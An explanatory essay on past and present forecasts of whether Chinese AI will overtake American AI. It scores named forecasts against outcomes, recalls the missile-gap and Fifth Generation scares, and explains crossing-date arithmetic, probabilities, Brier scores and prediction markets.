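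Early signs suggest the crackdown is working. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source said the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size, so better methods may make up for some of the delay.

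The limits on rented chips could separately widen the gap. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. If both sides progress steadily, a company's newest model is three months old on average when it releases one every six months, and six months old when it releases one every twelve. The longer interval alone would add three months to Moonshot's lag on average, and up to six months just before each release.

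## Past forecasts of Chinese leadership and how they turned out

Some of the best-known forecasts that China would overtake the United States in AI have now reached their target dates. They are hard to judge because newspapers shortened several of them, two forecasters took back part of what they had said almost at once, and the most quoted timetable was an American executive's paraphrase of a Chinese government target.

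### A target that became a forecast

China's State Council issued its national AI plan in July 2017. The plan set goals for officials and companies to work towards, and did not predict that they would succeed. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these targets:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
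| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The plan also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The 2025 technology goal was modest because it required China to lead in only "some" technologies. Its drones or video models would probably qualify. The industry goals were numerical, and China's industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times that year's target and above the 2030 target. But the government decides what counts as core AI, and an industry can earn that much without having the best models.

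Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, described the plan at a Washington conference on 1 November 2017. He said that China would catch up by 2020, that "by 2025 they will be better than us", and that it would dominate the AI industries by 2030. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was summarising what he had read and that he immediately attributed the claims to the Chinese government. His summary went further than the plan, which promised a lead in only some technologies by 2025.

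Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented Schmidt's summary of China's AI plan as his own prediction. Military Times (2017) made clear that he was describing the plan, but also reported him saying that Beijing was on track to meet it. Specialists also described the plan carelessly. A month later, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said that China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025.

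Schmidt gave his own forecast later in the session, when an audience member asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue but that China would catch up extremely quickly, so that by then the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States within five years.

Five years later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. No Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. Schmidt was therefore wrong about general-purpose models, although he hedged his forecast with "possibly". Kai-Fu Lee's forecast of a slight Chinese lead by about 2023 was wrong for the same reason. The 2025 date in the headline was also wrong. China came closest in February of that year, when DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes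 the AI Index.

Schmidt also chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. He wanted the government to spend more on research and to loosen immigration rules, partly so that Alphabet could hire Iranian computer scientists. He compared the moment to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which had frightened Americans into a national effort. He wanted another such effort, whether it came from fear or a wish to lead, and said, "I don't care how we get there". The alarming headline was better suited to prompting one than his cautious forecast was.

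### A good forecast about papers

In 2019 Cady and Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, made a much narrower prediction in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. They analysed more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018 and ranked each year's papers by citations. They then fitted a straight line to each country's share of the most-cited papers over the last five years, and extended the lines until they crossed. If the trends continued, China would pass the United States in 2019 among the most-cited half of papers, in 2020 among the top 10%, and in 2025 among the top 1%.

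The prediction for the top 10% was almost exactly right. A study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier, republished by KrASIA, found that China passed the United States in 2019. By 2021 China had 7,401 papers in that group, about 70% more than the United States. CSET found that China drew level in the top 5% in 2019, after producing half as many such papers as the United States in 2010. The date when China took the lead depends heavily on which papers are counted as AI, and the Financial Times count put it in 2016.

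The prediction for the top 1% is harder to check. The nearest test is a count of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026):

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| American lead | 31 | 24 | 16 | 5 |

The US lead in the top 100 AI papers shrank by nearly nine papers a year. At that pace China would have gone ahead in 2025, the year that Cady and Etzioni named. But the world produced about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, so the top 100 are only the top 0.04%. China leads in the top 10% and was still slightly behind in the top 0.04%, so it may well have passed the United States in the top 1% already.

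American papers still seem stronger at the very top. China has 33% of the articles on the Emerging Technology Observatory's list of what appear to be the most cited AI articles from 2019 to 2024, and the United States has 24%, but the American articles average 153 citations and the Chinese ones 115. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) cautions that citations measure attention more than quality. By its count, China wrote 36% of all AI papers in 2025 and the United States 12%.

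Cady and Etzioni forecast well because they chose something they could count, and a country's share of papers changes slowly. They had less at stake than a company would, though they used their result to criticise American obstacles to foreign students and researchers. Their success is of limited use for predicting which country will have the best models. China drew level in highly cited papers three years before ChatGPT, but American companies still built every frontier model from 2023 to 2025.

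### Overtaking "in the decade ahead"

Allison and Schmidt warned in *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (August 2020) that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI "in the decade ahead". Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, had published an earlier version, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, under his name alone. In it he thanked a technology leader who wished to stay anonymous, presumably Schmidt.

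The forecast runs until 2030, and it will be hard to score even then. The full essay, on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, compares the countries under six headings, including products, patents, competitions and talent, but doesn't specify which would decide who leads. It treats some contests as already over, such as mobile payments, where WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users and Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Allison and Schmidt also thought that America could still win if it woke up to the challenge, so a US lead in 2030 wouldn't necessarily prove them wrong.

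Two of their smaller predictions are easier to check. They expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced chips for the next decade, and so far it has. They also thought China would have the advantage if the 2020s were mainly about applying existing methods, and the United States would if the biggest advances came from breakthroughs. Language models were a breakthrough, and American companies led in them. Their remark that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power" looks less accurate now that laboratories compete for every chip they can get.

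Allison and Schmidt relied partly on earlier forecasts. They cited the Allen Institute's projection and repeated Lee's comparison of Chinese data to Saudi oil. Lee had also guided Allison around Beijing's technology district. Treating Schmidt, Lee, the Allen Institute and Allison as four separate warnings therefore counts some evidence more than once.

### Two executives who took it back

Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, resigned in 2021 in protest at how slowly the armed forces were adopting new technology. He then told the Financial Times that the United States would have "no competing fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years, and that in his opinion the contest was already over. Many outlets reported his remarks, including DW in *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Four days later, The Next Web contradicted him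 in the headline *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021).

Chaillan soon contradicted the reports too. "I never said we lost," he wrote on LinkedIn, according to Verdict. He now said that America would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up, but that China was already leading in AI and cyber capabilities. The 15-year forecast cannot be judged before 2036. The claim that China already led was wrong for general-purpose AI, as the release of ChatGPT showed a little over a year later. It is harder to judge for military software and hacking, which he knew better and which outsiders can hardly see. He was also the founder of a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies, so he stood to gain if federal officials became alarmed.

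Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, changed his position even faster. On 5 November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Later the same day, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". A week earlier he had said that the United States was "well ahead", though it could lose. In April he had called the contest an "infinite race", presumably meaning that it would have no final winner.

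Huang gave no date and did not define winning, so his forecast cannot be scored. "Nanoseconds" was a figure of speech, but every serious estimate of the gap at the time was in months.

Huang's reasons are more informative than his prediction. He complained that American states might bring in "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised electricity for companies that used Chinese chips. Nvidia wanted lighter rules at home and permission to sell its best chips in China, a market that Huang valued at $50 billion. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, noted that Huang might have a vested interest. The following month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Huang had been asking for this kind of decision, but there is no evidence that his remark caused it.

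### A leaderboard prediction that its publisher marked generously

The annual *State of AI Report* makes predictions for the next twelve months and scores them afterwards. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025), published on 9 October 2025, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (now Arena) or Artificial Analysis. Air Street Press (2025) shortened the prediction to "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard."

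In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place in Arena's web development ranking. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks the prediction as a hit, while noting that the model led on one task, not in general ability. But State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had already set a stricter test, under which a win on a narrow subtask "does not clear the bar" and the result should cover broad ability and survive routine updates of the ranking. The prediction failed that test, since Kimi K3 was only third on the Artificial Analysis index at release and twelfth in Arena's text ranking by September.

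An earlier forecast in the series also came true by a small margin. The 2024 report predicted that an open rival to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. Within months, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on one mathematics contest and 49.2% to 48.9% on a test of software repairs.

Nathan Benaich, who leads the report, founded Air Street Capital, a firm that invests in AI companies in the United States and Europe. A good record of predictions is good publicity for the firm, though a Chinese success wouldn't obviously help its investments. The firm also publishes its misses. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, so even people who follow AI for a living get about half of their one-year predictions fully right.

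### Forecasts that underrated China

A few years before these warnings, commentators commonly argued that China could not innovate. In *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can't* (2013), Wadhwa blamed the country's system rather than its people, since he knew that China had excellent laboratories and over a million new engineering graduates a year. The Diplomat's *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014) similarly held that Xi praised innovation in the abstract while China's system discouraged it in practice.

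Kirby and McFarlan (2014), in *Why China Can't Innovate*, described a widespread view of China as a land of rote learners where "breakthroughs are rare". Brookings' *The Ties that Bind* says a Harvard Business Review article, apparently the same one, predicted that Chinese innovation would wane because the state controlled universities too tightly.

None of these writers gave a date or a measure, but the claim that China cannot innovate is wrong. American developers recognise some of DeepSeek's methods as real advances, and Chinese universities produce much of the world's most-cited AI research. The milder claim about breakthroughs has held up better, because the transformer, ChatGPT and the first reasoning model all came from American companies. These writers had no obvious financial interest, but their argument was flattering to Western readers, who could conclude that free societies would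 stay ahead without much effort.

Frey (2020), in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, reached a similar conclusion two months before Allison and Schmidt published the opposite one. Frey's forecast has not been proved wrong, but it includes no date by which to judge it.

After October 2022, export controls on chips became the main reason to expect China to stay far behind. In May 2024 Schmidt, who had once predicted parity by 2022, said the American lead was probably two or three years. Epoch AI measured the gap that month at 14 months, the longest on record, and it soon shrank. In December Schmidt said China had caught up remarkably in six months. By then he was investing in AI companies and running a think tank that urges Washington to compete harder with China.

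People who expected export controls to hold back Chinese chips were more accurate than those who expected them to hold back Chinese models by years. In December 2025 Huang called Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in chip technology, though he warned against assuming that China can't manufacture (Fortune, 2025). Smuggling, foreign data centres and policy changes in Washington also mean that the effect of strict controls is untested. Dodge and Hochberg's estimate that strict controls could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years is too recent to judge.

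### The record so far

Apart from the industry targets in China's plan, only two of these forecasts, Cady and Etzioni's and the State of AI Report's, included both a date and a measure that outsiders could check.

| Who | When | Claim | Measure implied | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa, The Diplomat | 2013–14 | China can't innovate | None | Wrong as stated |
| State Council | July 2017 | Goals: lead in some technologies by 2025, main innovation centre by 2030 | Industry size | 2025 goals probably met, 2030 not due |
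| Schmidt, on the plan | November 2017 | China level by 2020, ahead by 2025 | None | Right for papers, wrong for models |
| Schmidt's own view | November 2017 | Level in five years, "possibly" | None | Wrong for models |
| Cady and Etzioni | 2019 | China ahead in the top 10% of papers by 2020, top 1% by 2025 | Citations | First right, second close but unsettled |
| Frey | June 2020 | China won't win | None | No date, so cannot be scored |
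| Allison and Schmidt | August 2020 | China overtakes in applying AI within a decade | Several | Not due, and surveys of use conflict |
| Chaillan | October 2021 | China leads now, America has no chance in 15 to 20 years | None | First part wrong for general-purpose AI, second not due |
| Schmidt | May 2024 | America two or three years ahead | None | Too high by Epoch AI's measure |
| State of AI Report | October 2025 | Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard | Rank | Yes for web development, no overall |
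| Huang | November 2025 | China will win | None | Too vague to score |

The table covers famous forecasts, and bold claims are more likely to become famous, so it is a poor guide to how well experts in general predict. These forecasters both underestimated and overestimated China's progress. China was most often ahead of schedule in papers and behind schedule in frontier models.

### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

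Americans have overestimated a rival's technology before. After Sputnik in October 1957, many feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Intelligence estimates ran as high as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for a response, tended to give the highest figures, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably even lower, and the United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union.

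The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had helped to mislead American forecasters by boasting about missile production. Their overestimate still fed a real arms race. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The comparison with AI has limits. Anyone can download and test most leading Chinese models, and these are months behind the American ones, whereas the Soviet missile force of 1961 was tiny. The comparison fits military AI better, because outsiders cannot inspect those systems.

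The second scare was about computers. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of machines that would reason from stored knowledge by running many logical steps at once. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might take over the industry. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold similar AI. Also in 1983, the Pentagon's research agency started its own programme, which it planned to spend about $1 billion on over a decade.

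The Japanese project produced working machines, but few people wanted them. Ordinary chips improved so quickly that specialised computers lost their advantage, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The wider fear of Japan lasted for years. Frey recalls a 1988 report on American experts who had studied Japan's new computers, after which "any illusions that America had maintained its wide lead evaporated".

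Japan's project relied on one approach to AI, which turned out to be the wrong one. China has dozens of companies, and most of them use the same basic methods as their American rivals, so one wrong choice is less likely to stop them. The fear of Japan did have some basis, because Japanese companies led the world in memory chips in the late 1980s, even as their government's AI plan was failing.

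## How to judge a forecast of who will lead

In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends on two indices of AI capability. Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The same person made both forecasts at the same time, so the difference comes mostly from the choice of index.

Even on the first index, the date depended on whether scaling01 compared countries or companies. The lines for the two countries crossed in late 2027, but Moonshot's line crossed Anthropic's in February 2027. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests in its index, and by early December the best American model was 18 points ahead on the new version. A Chinese lead by February now looks very unlikely, but nobody can score the forecast exactly because Artificial Analysis no longer uses the version that scaling01 used.

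### Why crossing dates are unstable

If the follower improves faster than the leader, a simple formula gives the time it needs to catch up:

time = gap ÷ (follower's yearly gain − leader's yearly gain)

Small errors in either growth rate can make a large difference to the result, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. If the leader keeps up that pace and starts eight points ahead, the follower's pace gives these dates:

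| Follower's gain per year | Gap closes by | Time to catch up | Date, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 0 a year | Never | Never |
| 14.5 points | 0.5 a year | 16 years | 2042 |
| 15 points | 1 a year | 8 years | 2034 |
| 16 points | 2 a year | 4 years | 2030 |

With a growth rate of 16 instead of 14.5, about a tenth higher, the follower overtakes the leader 12 years earlier. Nobody can measure these rates that precisely from a few models a year.

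The trends for individual companies show the same problem. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year, Z.ai 16.2 and Moonshot 13.8. In July, Z.ai's best model was nine points behind OpenAI's, and Moonshot's was less than four points behind. If the trends continued, Z.ai would catch OpenAI in a little under five years, but Moonshot never would, despite being closer in July. One model can also change a trend a lot. Anthropic gains 25 points a year if scaling01 includes Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, and 18.1 without it.

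Scores also get revised. Epoch AI later raised the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 from 149.9 to 150.85, just above GPT-5's 150. The revision cut GLM-5.1's measured lag from eight months to less than five, although neither model had changed.

Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. scaling01 suggests several possible reasons: catching up may be easier than leading, Chinese laboratories may train for the kinds of task in the index, they may distil American models, or they may just have been lucky. Most of these advantages would shrink as Chinese models drew level. For example, a laboratory that improves quickly by aiming for what American models can already do loses that advantage once it is ahead. A forecast that extends the recent trend in a straight line is therefore least reliable near the point where Chinese models would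 overtake American ones.

### How likely an eight-point gap is to close

A probability is more useful than a single date because it takes account of uncertainty about the trend. Suppose the gap is eight points, about the average between open and closed models in early 2026, and a forecaster expects it to shrink by one point a year. The forecaster is unsure of that rate and gives it a standard deviation of three points, which means about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between −2 and 4. The chance that the gap closes within three years is then:

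1. To close in three years, the gap has to shrink by at least 8 ÷ 3, or 2.67 points a year.
2. That is 1.67 points more than the forecaster expects, or 0.56 standard deviations.
3. In a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), about 29% of outcomes are more than 0.56 standard deviations above the average.

Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Gap | Expected closing rate | Standard deviation | Chance of closing within three years |
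|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 1 a year | 3 | 29% |
| 8 points | 1 a year | 1.5 | 13% |
| 8 points | 3 a year | 3 | 54% |
| 5 points | 1 a year | 3 | 41% |

The simple formula gives a single answer of eight years for the forecaster in the first row, but the same assumptions imply a 29% chance that the gap closes within three years and a 37% chance that it never closes.

The last row matters because the size of the gap is uncertain too. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and Kimi K3 at 157.3, a gap of about five points, but the likely ranges for the two scores overlap slightly.

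The closing rates and standard deviations in the table are assumptions, not estimates. The calculation also assumes that one unknown rate holds for all three years. If the yearly changes were independent, good and bad years would partly cancel out, and the chance that the gap had closed at the end of three years would fall from 29% to 17%.

Someone who thinks China will probably close an eight-point gap by the end of 2029 must expect it to shrink by more than 2.67 points a year. If American models keep gaining 14 points a year, Chinese models would have to gain almost 17.

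### What trend lines leave out

Governments can change a ranking suddenly, as when American export controls forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. Anthropic later restored the model with added safety filters that sometimes flagged ordinary programming requests as dangerous, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). So the government's decision may have affected the model's later test scores as well as its availability. Chip controls take longer to affect rankings, but they have also changed direction more than once.

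A forecast that extends a past trend can fail when a new training method arrives. Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best models' scores were rising by about six ECI points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected a top score of about 142 two years later, but Fable 5 scored 162. An American company introduced the new method, but DeepSeek had its own version within four months, so a breakthrough does not necessarily give the country that makes it a lasting lead.

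Secrecy makes even the starting point of a forecast uncertain. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that neither country's government nor its companies have an incentive to disclose progress or constraints. Outsiders therefore rarely see the state of the competition until an event like the release of DeepSeek's R1 reveals it. A trend based on released models can miss a better model that a company is holding back, or a chip shortage that will delay its next one.

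The largest uncertainty is probably AI that speeds up AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with the company's own research. By mid-2027 this makes OpenBrain's progress ten times as fast, which widens the American lead, but China narrows the lead by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

Much smaller changes would also upset a forecast. Suppose both countries gain 14 points a year and the United States is eight points ahead:

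- If only American laboratories double their pace, the gap grows to 22 points within a year.
- If both countries double their pace, the gap stays at eight points, but China needs only three and a half months to cover it instead of seven.
- If Chinese laboratories steal or successfully copy the best American model, the gap could almost disappear, at least until the next American model.

American laboratories have more chips than Chinese ones to run automated researchers, which makes the first case more likely than it would be with equal computing power. But the AI that does the research may itself be easy to copy.

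Experts disagree about when AI will be able to do long software tasks, and they have been changing their minds quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, expected this by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037.

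The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave much earlier dates than its previous forecasts. Every author now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Nextgov/FCW reported that month, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

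The evidence behind such forecasts is also hard to check. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programming, although it says the length of task an AI can complete is easier to measure. A forecast of who will lead in 2030 depends on these timelines, so one from last summer may rest on assumptions its author has since dropped.

### Seven things to check

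A forecast of AI leadership deserves more weight if it has most of the following:

1. A named measure. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough". It counted this as a hit because Chinese laboratories had won a contest in recognising activities in videos and trained an image model in four minutes. A less generous judge could have called it a miss.
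2. A date. Without one, a forecaster can always say that the event is still to come.
3. A probability. In April, Sentinel expected an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by 15 December 2026, on average. Its later forecast gave a 73% chance of a Chinese model at the level of Fable 5 by March 2027. A reader asked whether Sentinel had become more pessimistic, but the two are compatible, because a forecaster who thinks December is about as likely as not should give a higher probability for March.
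4. A base rate, meaning how often the event has happened before. All 13 of the reasoning models that set a new record on Epoch AI's index from September 2024 to June 2026 were American. A simple rule for events that have never happened, (0 + 1) ÷ (13 + 2), gives a 7% chance that the next record will be Chinese. On Arena, American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A forecast about Arena should therefore start from a much higher figure.
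5. A mechanism. Sentinel expects Chinese models to keep improving at their present pace unless they run short of chips. This tells readers what to watch, and which news should change the forecast.
6. A record of earlier forecasts, including the failures.
7. A forecaster with little to gain from being believed. In June, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports. Tang's company hopes to build it. Anthropic, which has published two scenarios for 2028, sells models that compete with Chinese ones and uses the scenarios to argue against making it easier for China to catch up.

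A forecaster with a stake in the outcome may still be right and may know things that outsiders don't. Tang, for example, has seen Z.ai's unreleased models. But his forecast is hard to check, because "on a par" could mean equal on one benchmark or on all of them. Sentinel, by contrast, defined a Fable-level model as one with an ECI score of at least 160, which anyone can look up.

Fable 5 scored about 160 when scaling01 wrote in July, but Epoch AI later raised its score to 162.5, so a Chinese model that scored 161 would now meet Sentinel's definition without matching Fable 5.

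### How to score a record

Once the date has passed, the Brier score measures how good a forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that China will lead by a certain date and another gives 60%:

| Forecast | Score if China leads | Score if it does not |
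|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If China does not lead, both forecasters favored the wrong outcome, but the confident one's score is more than twice as bad. Forecasters also do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

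One forecast isn't enough to judge a forecaster, since events with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. In autumn 2024, users of a RAND platform gave a 24% chance that a Chinese model would reach Arena's overall top three by January 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024)). One user gave it 4%. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, which presumably put it in the top three. If so, the group's Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, was 0.58, and that user's was 0.92. Both are poor, but a well-calibrated group would score 0.58 on about a quarter of the questions to which it gave a 24% chance.

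A list of hits and misses is less informative without probabilities. Excluding partly right predictions, the State of AI Report has 33 hits and 23 misses, but its editors did not say how sure they were of each prediction. If they had been 90% sure of every one, their average Brier score would be 0.34, worse than guessing. If they had been 59% sure, it would be 0.24, slightly better than guessing.

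Short-term forecasts can also help test long-term ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath. Nobody can score their forecasts for 2030 yet, but their forecasts for 2025 offer some evidence about whether they overestimate the pace of progress. Forecasters overestimated scores on another benchmark, but the article cautions that this single result may have been due to chance.

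### What forecasting platforms say

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of eight cents implies roughly an 8% chance. Several markets have asked about Chinese AI leadership at the end of 2026:

| Question | What counts | Chance | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: will a Chinese company have the best model by 31 December? | Highest score in Arena's text ranking, with ties excluded | 8% | May 2026 |
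| Polymarket: will ByteDance have a number one model by 31 December? | Highest rank on Arena | 15% | May 2026 |
| Polymarket: will DeepSeek have the best model at the end of December? | Best model on that date | 2% | July 2026 |
| Kalshi: which company will lead in coding on 31 December? | LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time | No bids for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu | August 2026 |

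The first question has the clearest rules. Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* explains that Polymarket uses Arena's scores without the correction for answer style and lists the main companies that count as Chinese. The price predates Kimi K3, but that model reached only twelfth place in Arena's text ranking, so it gave traders little reason to expect a Chinese lead there.

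The first two prices seem to contradict each other, because ByteDance cannot be more likely to lead than all Chinese companies together. The rules may explain part of this. Arena can give several models the same rank, so a shared first place might count under the second rule but not the first.

Thin trading is another likely reason. In June the first question had attracted only about $25,000 from 195 traders, while a question about whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month had attracted $1.9 million (Struct). Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* showed $1,157 traded on the ByteDance contract. It also showed a 9% chance for Alibaba, although nobody had traded that contract. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed DeepSeek at 2%, also with no trades.

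It also matters whether a forecast is about who will lead by a date or on that date. Polymarket's chances for individual companies added up to about 250%, which is possible because several companies can each lead at some point before the deadline. Only one can lead at a fixed moment, such as 10 a.m. on 31 December, so any company now behind should have a lower chance of leading then.

Experts and traders can also disagree about the same question. In August, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic nearly a 60% chance of leading LiveBench's coding average at the end of the year, while a panel of eight experts gave it 35% and OpenAI 36.7% (商傳媒). The panel gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi had not listed. One of these was Abacus.AI, an American company that had built its model from the Chinese model Kimi K3 and was in fifth place, four places above it. If Abacus.AI's model won, every contract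 in Kalshi's market would be worthless, and people could argue about whether China or the United States had won.

Traders see little chance of a Chinese lead in the near term. By October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having that month's best model and Anthropic 23%, and every company that 商傳媒 named in its report was American. But these markets mostly measure Arena votes and their questions end within months, so they are almost no help in predicting who will lead in 2030.

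Forecasts on other platforms cover different kinds of lead. On Metaculus, people predict without betting money, and one question is how long China will take to match the first Western training run of 10^26 operations. *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) gives a median of 11.6 months, from only 14 forecasters. This measures the gap in the size of training runs, and the gap in ability could be shorter if Chinese laboratories use better methods.

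Metaculus also asked whether there would be a "frontier" Chinese model before 2027. The question opened in January 2024, forecasters gave it an 81% chance, and it resolved yes in February (Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024)). By Epoch AI's revised scores, no Chinese model passed even GPT-4, released in March 2023, until September 2024. Someone who read only the question's title might think China had already caught up.

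### Turning a vague forecast into one that can be scored

In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future judged that Beijing was "unlikely to sustainably surpass" American AI leadership by 2030 (Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025)). It gave a date and a mechanism, since it said China would have to overcome problems with computing, chipmaking and the spread of AI through its economy. But it left "leadership", "sustainably" and "unlikely" open. A version that anyone could score might read:

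> There is a 25% chance that, at every point in the six months ending on 31 December 2030, the highest-scoring released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index will come from a company based in China. Ties do not count as a Chinese lead. If Epoch AI has revised the index, its latest scores apply to the whole period. If Epoch AI no longer publishes the index, the forecast is void.

The rule about revisions follows Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which uses the latest official scores at the end of the year. Six months is one reasonable reading of "sustainably". Recorded Future may also have been thinking of industry or military power, each of which would need its own forecast and measures.

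The 25% is only an example of what "unlikely" could mean. American intelligence analysts are supposed to use the word for chances between 20% and 45%. The method in the worked example gives results in the same range. China would have to close the gap by the middle of 2030 to have led for six months by the end of that year. With China eight points behind at the end of 2026 and a standard deviation of three points a year, its chance of closing the gap in time would be 33% if the gap was expected to shrink by one point a year, and 22% if it was expected to stay the same.

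Two forecasters who wrote in 2025 that China was "unlikely" to lead could have meant 25% and 45%. If China did not lead, their Brier scores would be 0.06 and 0.20. If it did, their scores would be 0.56 and 0.30.
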